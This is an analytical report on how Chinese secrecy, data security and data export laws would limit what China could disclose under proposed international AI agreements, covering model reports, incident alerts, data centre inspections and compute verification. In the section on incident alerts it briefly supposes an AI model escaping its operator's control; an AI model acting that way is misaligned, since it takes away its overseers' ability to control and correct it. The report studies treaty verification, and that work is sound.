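# China's state secrets, data security and counter-espionage laws as obstacles to transparency under an international AI agreement

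## What an AI agreement would ask China to disclose

Four bodies of Chinese law limit what people and organisations in China may share with foreigners: the State Secrets Law, the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the rules on sending data abroad. These laws matter for AI because some researchers and officials want states to agree on limits or safety rules for the most advanced AI systems, and to let one another check compliance. Those checks would require disclosure, and Chinese companies and agencies bound by these laws hold much of what a treaty partner would need to see.

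No treaty in force requires any state to report its AI models to others, warn them of AI incidents or admit inspectors to its data centres. The United States and China took a small step in that direction in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*). The duties described below are therefore proposals.

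This report uses four technical terms throughout. The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Evaluation results* are the findings of tests on a model, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon and how well its safeguards hold. An *AI data centre* is a facility housing specialised chips, often many thousands, on which developers train models and run them for users.

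### The model report

A model report is a declaration to treaty partners or an international body about a particular AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a very detailed draft agreement. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3×10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to report all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the treaty's technical body would examine the code and data under supervision, either on site or through a secure link. They could also request copies of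 the model's weights during and after training.

That is about the most an agreement could require, and a milder one would require less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that developers must test future models for how much they ease access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. A report under such a rule could consist of test results, a description of the safeguards and enough identifying detail to match the released model to the tested one. Even so, a milder agreement may reduce disclosure less than it appears to. The paper argues that, under any rule, much of the work is establishing which models, data and code a developer actually used, because the right tests can't be run on them until that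 is known.

### The incident alert

An incident alert is a prompt warning from one government to another about a serious event involving an AI model, such as thieves stealing its weights, the model escaping its operator's control, or attackers using it to break into networks in several countries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that either side should be able to send such warnings. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

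The contents of an alert also have to be inferred. For the recipient to act on it, an alert would presumably need to include the model and its developer, the time and nature of the event, the systems affected and whether the developer has contained the problem. It might also have to include a description of the technical weakness behind the incident. That is the most awkward item to disclose, because attackers could use the description as readily as defenders if the weakness has not been repaired.

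Scher and colleagues include a narrow duty of this kind, requiring a state that discovers a training run above the permitted size to halt and report it. They would also give a government that receives a formal concern about its compliance from another party 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify the matter. The government would have to complete any domestic procedure for clearing information for release within those five days.

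### The inspection

Inspectors would visit a facility to compare what a state has declared with what is there. They would belong to an *inspectorate*, which could be an international body or a team from another party to the agreement. The host state would receive them through its *national authority*, the domestic body that also files its declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspections that states could begin at once, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

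The later draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It would confine every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) to declared sites. Within 120 days, each state would hand over a register of these clusters giving the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. At the declared sites, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, read the operator's account of what the chips were doing, and have some of the declared work rerun to check that account.

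For suspected sites, the draft provides for *challenge inspections*. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours to a team that both it and the accusing state had approved, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so on the draft's wording either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Chinese and American officials could also interview each other's AI researchers, and the researchers' home state could supervise.

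### Who holds the information, and who would receive it

In China, the information an agreement would ask for is probably held by the companies that develop AI models and those that supply the computing power. Some firms, such as Alibaba, do both, and smaller developers often rent computing power from them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also has some test results, because since 2023 it has required developers of many public-facing generative AI services to file them with it and submit security assessments. These results deal largely with prohibited content.

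| Duty | Information | Likely holder in China | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | Weights, training code, training data | Developer; a cloud operator if the developer rents its machines | Treaty body, and through it other parties |
| Model report | Training compute | Developer; cloud operator, in its usage records | Treaty body, and through it other parties |
| Model report | Evaluation results and safeguards | Developer; regulator, for the parts it requires | Treaty body, and through it other parties |
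| Incident alert | Time, nature, cause and spread of the event | Developer or cloud operator at first, then regulators; security agencies or the military if an attack is involved | The other government's contact point |
| Inspection | Chip locations, types, numbers and serial numbers | Data centre or cloud operator; the military for its own sites | Inspectorate |
| Inspection | Records of power use, network traffic and workloads | Data centre or cloud operator; the military for its own sites | Inspectorate |

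Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body (the "treaty body" in the last column) must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. The precautions could keep a Chinese declaration from the press or third countries, but not from the United States, which is surely the reader Chinese officials would worry about most. American declarations would likewise reach China. An agreement with a more independent body could require less sharing, but the two leading AI powers might then trust that body's findings less.

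### Why checking needs disclosure, and why states fear it

Scher and Thiergart define verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Some of it requires no cooperation. The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand. But a satellite image of a building does not show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

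According to Baker and colleagues, a state must show both that its declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. At known data centres, inspectors can check for undeclared use by taking the total hours the chips could have worked, subtracting the hours that verified declarations account for, and seeing whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working at half their capacity would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours. A gap of little more than a day in the logs of a large data centre could therefore conceal a run that the treaty forbids, so an inspectorate would need more than monthly totals or a few sample records.

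Records detailed enough to rule out a violation also show everything else the chips did. If an armed force or intelligence agency rents capacity in the same data centre, its work appears in the same logs. Scher and colleagues accept that such agencies may not want any monitoring of their own data centres. For sensitive sites, they suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, but admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A register of chip locations is also a list of military targets. One advantage of gathering chips in fewer places, according to the draft, is that the sites become easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

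The commercial worry is that a competitor who obtained the weight files would get the product of an expensive training run for nothing. With the training code and data, that competitor could also learn how to do the next run. China has another reason to be cautious about the chip register, because the types and serial numbers of its chips could show how many American-designed processors have reached the country despite US export controls, and how many its own manufacturers can produce.

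An American laboratory or defence contractor would object to much the same disclosures. Negotiators have two broad ways to address these objections. *Managed access* lets the host cover or withhold sensitive items if it offers another way to show compliance. *Confidentiality-preserving verification* uses technical means to confirm a fact about the computing without exposing the weights, code or data, but Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

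### The Chinese laws and the agencies that enforce them

The State Secrets Law dates from 1988. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised it in 2010 and again in February 2024, with effect from 1 May 2024. The current text, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), covers "matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests" once officials have classified them by legal procedure. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection and its local counterparts enforce it. The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, sorts data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause and restricts what organisations may give to foreign authorities. Industry regulators, the police, the state security organs and the Cyberspace Administration share its enforcement. The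 Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which the Standing Committee revised in 2023 with effect from 1 July that year, punishes spying and the unlawful supply of protected information to foreigners. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, leads its enforcement. The data export rules rest on the Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017), the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (in force since 2021) and detailed measures from the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews certain data before they may leave the mainland.

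These texts differ in rank, which matters to anyone negotiating an exception. *Laws*, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank below the constitution. The *administrative regulations* of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, followed by the *rules* of individual ministries and agencies. A lower text may not contradict a higher one, and a ministry's rule may not impose new duties on citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation. The State Council followed the 2024 state secrets law with a revised implementing regulation, which ranks below it and has been in force since 1 September 2024 (China Justice Observer, *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law*, 2024). The Cyberspace Administration's measures on data exports are agency rules, the lowest of the three levels.

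The Cyberspace Administration can loosen its own data export measures, as it did in March 2024, but it cannot lift a prohibition that the State Secrets Law imposes. Only the legislature can amend that law, though this need not take long. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that the Standing Committee approved the 2024 revision after two readings, while most laws go through three.

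## How information becomes a state secret and who may release it

Under the State Secrets Law, information becomes a state secret when an authorised official classifies it through a set procedure. The weights of a Chinese model, or the number of chips in a data centre, are not secret just because a foreign government wants to know them. But the law complicates a treaty because its categories are very broad, the lists specifying what they cover are often not public, and staff who are unsure whether something is secret must treat it as secret until someone more senior decides.

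### The seven categories and three levels

Article 13 of the law, in the National People's Congress text, covers secrets in seven fields:

1. major policy decisions of the state
2. national defence and the armed forces
3. diplomacy and foreign affairs, together with matters that China has promised foreign parties to keep confidential
4. economic and social development
5. science and technology
6. state security work and criminal investigations
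7. anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection designates

A matter in one of these fields qualifies only if a leak could harm national security and interests, but those interests include economic ones. The wording is also circular, because the fifth category covers "secrets concerning science and technology" without saying which technology is secret. WilmerHale notes that the 2024 revision kept the original definition.

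The law sorts secrets into three levels by the harm a leak would do. For each level, it also sets the usual maximum period of secrecy and the bodies that may classify information. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, publishes the full Chinese text beside the 2010 version.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and those they authorise |
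| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The same bodies, plus those of prefecture-level cities (the tier below provinces) and those they authorise |
| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | As for "secret" |

Thirty years is not a firm limit on secrecy, because officials can renew a term before it expires, and when they cannot fix a date they set a condition for release instead.

### Who classifies, and what happens in cases of doubt

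The *scope-of-secrets lists* give the categories their content by setting out which matters in each field are state secrets. The National Administration, which together with its provincial offices makes up the *secrecy administration*, writes the civilian lists. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the military ones. Under the 2010 law, the National Administration had to draw up its lists jointly with the foreign affairs, police, state security and other central authorities. Since 2024 it may also act alone, so in principle it could add frontier AI models to a list, or remove them, without another agency's agreement.

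The Implementing Regulations issued by China's State Council, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), require each entry on a list to give the name of the matter, its secrecy level and term, who may know it, and the tier of government at which it arises. The secrecy administration must consult the bodies concerned and outside experts before it changes a list. But Article 15 of the State Secrets Law requires publication only within a relevant circle, so a private developer or a foreign negotiator may be unable to check whether a list includes, for example, the size of a computing cluster.

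The employee handling the information compares it with the list as soon as it is created, then proposes a classification level, how long it should apply and who may read the information. The head of the organisation, or someone the head has designated, approves the proposal. Central, provincial and city bodies can delegate classification authority in writing, but the recipient cannot pass it on. Since 2024, the secrecy administration has also been able to grant this authority directly in special cases where ordinary delegation does not work. This is presumably how a private AI company doing secret work for the state would get authority to classify if it needed it, because it has no parent ministry.

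Under Article 18 of the law and the matching article of the regulations, a text that summarises, compiles or elaborates on an existing secret is also classified at that secret's level. If the computing power of one military cluster is secret, a national declaration that includes the figure is secret too. Officials can limit this by marking the *secret points*, the passages or figures that need protection, which makes the rest easier to release. The law encourages such marking but does not require it.

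The rules for doubtful cases favour secrecy. An organisation that believes a matter should be classified but lacks the authority to classify it must first protect it, then ask its superior, or the secrecy administration if it has no superior. The same applies to a matter that seems to meet the legal test but appears on no list. This is likely to happen with AI, because new kinds of tests and failures appear faster than officials revise the lists. The organisation assigns a provisional classification level and has ten working days to report it, and the secrecy administration has another ten to decide. The information could therefore be withheld for four weeks, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give a government five days to clarify a concern about its compliance.

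If two bodies disagree about an existing classification, the one that made it decides first. The objector can then take the dispute to the secrecy administration, which makes the final decision under Article 25. Until it rules, everyone must apply the highest level that any party has claimed.

When prosecutors or investigators handle a suspected leak, they ask the secrecy administration to determine whether the information was a state secret. It has 30 days to decide, which it can extend by another 30, and its decision is based on the law and the lists. An engineer therefore can't assume that an unmarked file is safe to give to an inspector. Under the law, officials can be disciplined for classifying either too much or too little if serious consequences follow. But a leak is much easier to notice and to blame on someone than an unnecessary secret, so most officials would probably err on the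 side of classifying.

### Giving a secret to a foreigner

A Chinese body that wants to share a secret with a treaty partner can either declassify it or hand it over while it remains secret.

The body that classified the information, or that body's superior, decides whether to declassify it. These bodies must review their secrets every year and declassify early those whose disclosure would no longer do harm. When a body decides to publish something that it had kept secret while working on it, formal publication counts as declassification. None of this requires a court or the legislature. But declassification removes the law's protection against everyone at once, which is a drawback because China might well be willing to show Washington a figure that it would not want in a newspaper.

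The 2010 law set a fairly clear procedure for sharing information that remained secret. Under Article 30, a body that needed to give a secret to a foreign party had to get approval from the competent department of the State Council or of a provincial government, and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the current law contains neither requirement and requires the body only to follow the relevant state rules. The article also now covers organisations that foreigners have set up inside China, so a Chinese ministry could not avoid it by delivering documents to an inspectorate's office in Beijing.

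The Implementing Regulations restored part of what the law had dropped. Under Article 44, the disclosing body must carry out a review and assessment, sign a confidentiality agreement, and ensure that the recipient meets the secrecy requirements. The article still does not name the authority that approves the disclosure and refers to other state secrecy rules.

A foreign negotiator can no longer learn from the statute who must approve giving a secret to foreigners. Yet the change may help a treaty, because the law now leaves the procedure to lower-level rules. The State Council could write a special procedure for treaty declarations without asking the legislature to amend the law. Both versions of the law allow the government to give secrets to foreigners if it has permission.

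The duty to supervise the recipient could be harder to meet than the requirement for approval. If the treaty body shared everything with the US government, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese ministry would have to ensure that American officials handled its material according to Chinese rules. The United States would be unlikely to accept any supervision beyond giving a written promise. The duty might be workable if the recipient were a small technical body with its own secure premises.

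Article 28 bans anyone from mailing or shipping an object containing state secrets out of the country. Carrying or transmitting one abroad requires approval from the competent department. These objects include paper, discs and drives, and a drive could hold a model's weights. The regulations bar top secret material from leaving the country unless other state rules allow it. If China classified a model's weights as top secret, foreign inspectors would probably have to examine them in China. Under Article 40 of the law, nobody may open a military zone, or another site that is itself a state secret and closed to outsiders, without approval from the authorities concerned.

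All these procedures apply to state organs and to organisations that handle state secrets, which can include companies. Individual employees have no procedure of their own for getting a disclosure approved. If a treaty relied on Chinese researchers answering questions on the spot, someone would have to clear their answers beforehand.

### Data that become secret when combined

Article 36, added in 2024, deals with *aggregation*, in which pieces of data that are harmless individually reveal a state secret when combined. The secrecy administration and other departments must set up controls against this risk, and organisations must give the combined data stricter protection. The regulations add monitoring and assessment but no test for when combined data becomes a secret. In an official interview, the head of the secrecy administration presented the provision as a way to bring the law into line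 with the Data Security Law (reproduced in English in Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*).

The chip register is the item in a proposed AI agreement most exposed to this rule. A cloud company can probably say how many processors it has in one building without revealing a state secret, and many companies publicize such figures. But a complete national register would reveal military targets and China's stock of American chips, and would let an analyst estimate the country's total computing power and how fast it is growing. Those are facts about defence and the economy, both of which are on the list in Article 13.

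Each company could lawfully file its own figures, but once the national authority combined them, the result might be a state secret. The government, rather than the companies, would then face the legal problem and could resolve it by approving the disclosure. The problem would be much harder to resolve if companies had to send their figures directly to a foreign body under the treaty, because no company can know what could be learned by combining its figures with those of the others.

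### Secrets kept on behalf of other states

A treaty would also bring foreign information into China, which the State Secrets Law could help protect. The third category in Article 13 includes secrets that China has a duty to foreign parties to keep. If an AI agreement contained a confidentiality clause, Chinese officials could use this category to classify American declarations, inspection findings or descriptions of software weaknesses.

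Classification would give the material the same protection as China's own secrets. Officials would have to limit access to the smallest group that needed it for work, record who had read anything classified at the two higher levels, and store the material on approved systems. Anyone responsible for a leak could be disciplined or prosecuted. This is stronger protection than many treaty partners could offer through a promise alone, and an American negotiator could reasonably ask China to commit to it.

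The protection for another state's information has gaps. Under the general test in Article 13, the information qualifies only if a leak could harm China's own security and interests. Harm to the other state alone is not enough. Chinese officials could argue that breaking a promise of confidentiality would damage China's foreign relations, but the decision would be theirs. The law also limits who may know a secret, but not what the state may do with it. If the Ministry of State Security had a work reason to see an American report on a weakness in a widely used program, nothing in this category would stop it from reading and using the report. The treaty would have to set rules on use.

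The same category covers secrets that arise in diplomacy. China could classify its negotiating papers, its exchanges with an inspectorate and perhaps the fact that another state had accused it of a violation. An agreement that relied on publicity to deter cheating would need to specify in advance which of these the parties could publish.

### Work secrets, and whether the revision widened the risk

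A *work secret*, a looser category below state secrets, is information that a state organ or related entity produces or obtains in its duties, and that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if it leaked. Article 64 of the 2024 law requires such bodies to protect work secrets and leaves the details to separate measures. Under the legislature's October 2023 draft, a leak would have had to obstruct the body's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final text requires only "some adverse effect" (一定不利影响), which is an easier test to meet. Under the Implementing Regulations, each central department draws up its own list of work secrets and files it with the secrecy administration.

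Many foreign commentators thought Article 64's rule on work secrets extended secrecy to ordinary business information. Geotechnopolit argues instead that the rule binds government staff and has little to do with companies. It points out that the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already obliged officials to keep work secrets, and that the United States has a comparable class called Controlled Unclassified Information. It also describes changes that tighten the discipline on classifiers, including requiring lists to be necessary and reasonable and replacing periodic reviews with yearly ones. It concedes, however, that the boundaries of work secrets are unclear, and that the revised Counter-Espionage Law obliges citizens and organisations to keep any work secrets about counter-espionage that they know.

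This account of the text seems broadly right. Articles 64 and 37 are addressed to public bodies and organisations that handle secrets, and the new wording on necessity and yearly review should, if anything, reduce the number of secrets. But other changes broaden or tighten the controls. The secrecy administration may write lists on its own, open data can become secret when aggregated, Article 37 covers foreign bodies inside China, and staff who have held secrets face tighter travel limits after they leave their posts.

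The argument about foreign companies matters less for a treaty than it seems, because officials would be the ones filing declarations and answering inspectors. The Cyberspace Administration could list the test results that developers file with it as work secrets. An official who passed them to a foreign government without authority would then risk punishment even if they contained no state secrets. The regulations provide for discipline rather than prison, and only in serious cases, but that may be enough to deter a civil servant from answering a foreigner's question before the deadline.

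### Could a frontier model be a state secret?

Nothing in Article 13 excludes the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time), the compute used to build it or its test results. The article lists science and technology as a category and counts economic harm, and a frontier model has obvious military uses. Under 2015 rules on science and technology secrecy from the science ministry and the secrecy administration, officials can classify technology if disclosing it would reduce China's competitiveness in science, a standard that a frontier model could easily meet. The rules exclude technology that is already public in China or abroad.

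That exclusion covers a large share of Chinese AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, and a state gains nothing by classifying a file that is already on computers all over the world. Classification remains an open question only for closed models, unreleased models and those the state has commissioned.

China has a strong practical reason not to classify the weights of even closed models. Article 31 of the law prohibits storing or processing state secrets on ordinary information systems, and connecting a secret system to the internet without protective measures that meet state standards. Companies that do secret work must generally staff it with Chinese citizens and use approved premises and equipment. A commercial chatbot's weights run on thousands of networked machines to answer questions from the public. If those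 weights were a state secret, the company would have to rebuild its data centres to comply with secrecy rules or withdraw the product. Classification makes more sense for a model that serves the armed forces or security agencies, or for a new model that the government wants to hold back.

Training compute is a single number, and publishing it seldom helps anyone copy the model. Researchers know the figure for DeepSeek's V3, for example, with no obvious harm so far. A compute figure would become sensitive if it exposed the capacity of a military cluster or if someone combined it with many other figures. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring disclosure only of whether a training run stayed below a limit, rather than the exact amount of compute used.

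Test results are the hardest information to categorize because their sensitivity depends on what the testers find. A report that a model refuses to help with biological weapons is good publicity, but one that shows how to make it help, or lists flaws the model has found in the software of Chinese power stations, would be dangerous in any country's hands. Chinese officials could classify such a report as a secret concerning science and technology or state security. A treaty partner would also be most interested in these dangerous results. A report that gave the type of test, the date and a grade, but kept the prompts and detailed outputs in China, would be much more likely to fall outside the state secrets law.

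Private developers generally have no power to classify information, and no published rule declares their models secret as a category. An unpublished list might do so, but outsiders cannot tell. The best public evidence of how Beijing wants to treat frontier models comes from a different branch of law.

### The 2026 talks and the new export controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had held meetings with leading technology companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai took part, as did officials from the state planning agency (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the three anonymous sources said the limits under discussion would cover both closed and more open models.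 One said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The scope was unsettled, and the restrictions might have applied only to future models.

The idea of a new offence rests on that one source, but such an offence would matter because a company's weights and training code are now trade secrets, which the owner can choose to disclose. If leaking them became a security crime, employees would have reason to fear a treaty inspection even if no official had classified anything. How much they had to fear would depend largely on whether the offence exempted disclosures that the company or the government had approved.

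Part of the plan became public on 16 October 2026, when *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Consultation ran until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. But a duty to register certain exports in advance took effect immediately and remains in force until the new catalogue takes effect. It applies when a Chinese holder of a listed technology transfers ownership of it abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control, and the Ministry of Commerce can add further cases. On 22 October a state-linked social media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from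 going global* (2026).

The notice is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, not on the State Secrets Law, and it creates no offence of leaking AI technology. It is milder than the July reports suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls do not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

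However, the draft proposes an outright ban for its top tier. This tier covers the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists criteria for other large models, including training compute of 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or a world top-ten ranking on certain assessments. The compute threshold is a hundred times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would permit, so new models would not reach it under an agreement that strict, although they could still qualify by their ranking.

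It is not settled whether a treaty disclosure would count as an export. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that this depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. By that standard, sending a copy of a restricted model's weights to an inspectorate's foreign headquarters would need a licence, and sending a banned model's weights would be unlawful. A statement of how much compute a developer had used would probably not count as an export, because it transfers no technology. A test that inspectors ran inside a Chinese data centre without taking the weights away also appears not to count.

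The spokesperson also said that exports for open-source projects, joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards would get automatic licences, and that China would give extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it has promoted, when they share technology or write rules together. The ministry was thus prepared to ease its controls for international cooperation that China favours, even before the catalogue was final. It could do the same for declarations and inspections under an AI agreement, if China's leaders wanted one.

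## When data may leave China

The October 2026 export controls cover technology, and separate rules cover records such as chat logs and test results. These rules restrict only personal information and *important data*, so most records may leave China freely. But regulators have published only part of the catalogues that determine whether an AI company's test results or computing logs are important data.

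### General, important and core data

The NPC Standing Committee's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Article 21 grades data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, leaked or misused them. In practice this produces three classes:

- *Core data* bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. They come under a stricter regime, which the law leaves to other rules.
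- *Important data* could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if they leaked or someone misused them. They concern particular fields, groups or regions, or reach a certain precision and scale. This definition comes from a 2024 State Council regulation, which the Cyberspace Administration quoted in a set of official answers in April 2025 (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*).
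- *General data* are everything else.

A national coordination mechanism oversees the catalogues of important data, and each ministry and region draws up a detailed catalogue for its own sector or area. A national standard issued in March 2024 gives them a common method for identifying such data. Companies must use such standards to identify the important data they hold and declare it to the authorities, who are then supposed to notify the company of the result or publish it.

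Regulators have defined important data in much more detail for some fields than for others. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) counted 29 tests for important data in the 2026 guidelines on exporting car data. One covers data that could be used to work out the location of a military zone, and others draw on the catalogue of restricted technologies. No ministry seems to have published a comparable national list for AI.

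The export routes below do not apply to data involving state secrets, which Article 53 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* leaves to the State Secrets Law. A company therefore has to determine whether a file contains a state secret before it considers those routes. Approval from the Cyberspace Administration would presumably not protect the company if the secrecy administration later found a secret in the file.

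### The three export routes

The current thresholds come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024), in force since 22 March 2024. For personal information, a company counts the people whose data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year, including each person only once. *Sensitive* personal information includes health, financial and biometric details, religious beliefs, movements, and anything about children under 14.

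| What the company sends abroad | Route |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
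| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Data that are neither personal nor important | None |

These thresholds apply to ordinary companies. Operators of *critical information infrastructure*, the networks the state has designated as vital in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications, need a security assessment to export any personal information or important data, unless an exemption applies. No public list names these operators, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular cloud company is one. Ordinary companies also need an assessment to export important data, though some English translations of the 2024 provisions omit important data from the clause on these companies. *数据跨境流动新规正式生效* (2024), a note on the new rules by Han Kun's lawyers, confirms the requirement.

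A *security assessment* is a review by the Cyberspace Administration under its 2022 measures, the *数据出境安全评估办法*. The company must first assess the risks itself, examining whether the export is lawful and necessary, how much data is involved and how sensitive it is, and whether the recipient can keep it safe. It then files through the provincial office, which has five working days to check the papers. The national office has another seven working days to accept the case and 45 to decide it, or longer if the case is complex. The process can therefore take about eleven weeks even in an ordinary case. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a five-day deadline, which a company that needed an assessment could not help its government meet unless it had cleared the data beforehand.

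A company that fails may not send the data. It has 15 working days to ask for a second review, and the result of that review is final, according to official answers from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2022). A pass lasts three years, up from two before 2024, and covers only the transfers that the company declared.

Under the *standard contract*, the company and the foreign recipient sign a template written by the Cyberspace Administration, and the company files it with the provincial office. The recipient must accept Chinese law and the regulator's supervision, which a foreign business can do but a foreign government or an international inspectorate probably could not. Under *certification*, an approved body checks how the parties handle the data. Detailed measures for certification took effect on 1 January 2026.

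The provisions also exempt several kinds of transfer. Data from trade, academic cooperation, manufacturing or marketing need no procedure if they are neither personal nor important. Personal information may go abroad without a procedure when a contract with the individual requires it, such as a hotel booking, when a company needs it to manage staff across borders, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property. The emergency exemption might cover victims' details in an urgent incident alert. None of these exemptions covers important data.

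A free trade zone may write a *negative list* of the data that still need one of the three routes, and companies there can export all other data without using one. The province must approve the list before the zone files it with the national authorities. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026) reports that in April the city extended its list from its special zones to its whole territory.

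### What has changed since 2024

The Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024) took effect on 1 January 2025. They moved much of the data export system from agency rules into a State Council regulation, which the Cyberspace Administration cannot change alone. Article 37 requires a security assessment before important data leave China, but companies need not file for one unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

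Two other articles could help an AI agreement. Article 35 allows a company to send personal information abroad when a legal duty requires it, presumably a duty under Chinese law. Article 36 allows companies to follow the conditions for exporting personal information in a treaty China has joined instead. An agreement could therefore set its own terms for exporting user data without any amendment to Chinese law. The regulations have no similar article for important data, the category for which an AI agreement would most need one.

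The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mainly change the fines. Critical infrastructure operators must still store personal information and important data in China. A new article on AI provides for state support for research and computing infrastructure and for closer monitoring of risks, but it sets no rule on exporting models.

From 20 August 2026, further measures set out how companies that handle important data must carry out a yearly risk assessment and report it to the authorities, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment*. Under the Data Security Law, these reports include the types and quantities of important data a company holds. Chinese regulators should therefore gradually learn which AI developers hold important data, even if foreign negotiators do not.

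### Are weights, compute logs and test results important data?

All three are records of information, so the Data Security Law covers them. Whether they are also important data is less clear. The most specific published answer is in the new edition of Beijing's negative list, which city officials released on 11 May 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing expands negative list of outbound data transfer*, 2026).

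That list, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, has a part on AI training data. It classes valuable and sensitive research and development data as important if they bear on the industry's competitiveness. Examples include algorithm source code, "foundation model data" (基础模型数据) and "test data" (测试数据). A second entry covers text, images and audio that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if leaked.

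Read broadly, the entry's terms cover a model's weights, as foundation model data, and the results of safety evaluations, as test data. But notes at the end of the same part limit the entry to exports of training data, which they define as the samples that developers feed into a model. Weights and test results are not such samples. Neither is source code, which the entry names, so the entry and the notes are inconsistent. If an official cited the entry to require an assessment for a safety report, the company's lawyer could cite the notes to argue that none was needed.

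As with the State Secrets Law, the doubt applies only to closed and unreleased models, because leaking weights that anyone can already download would do no further harm.

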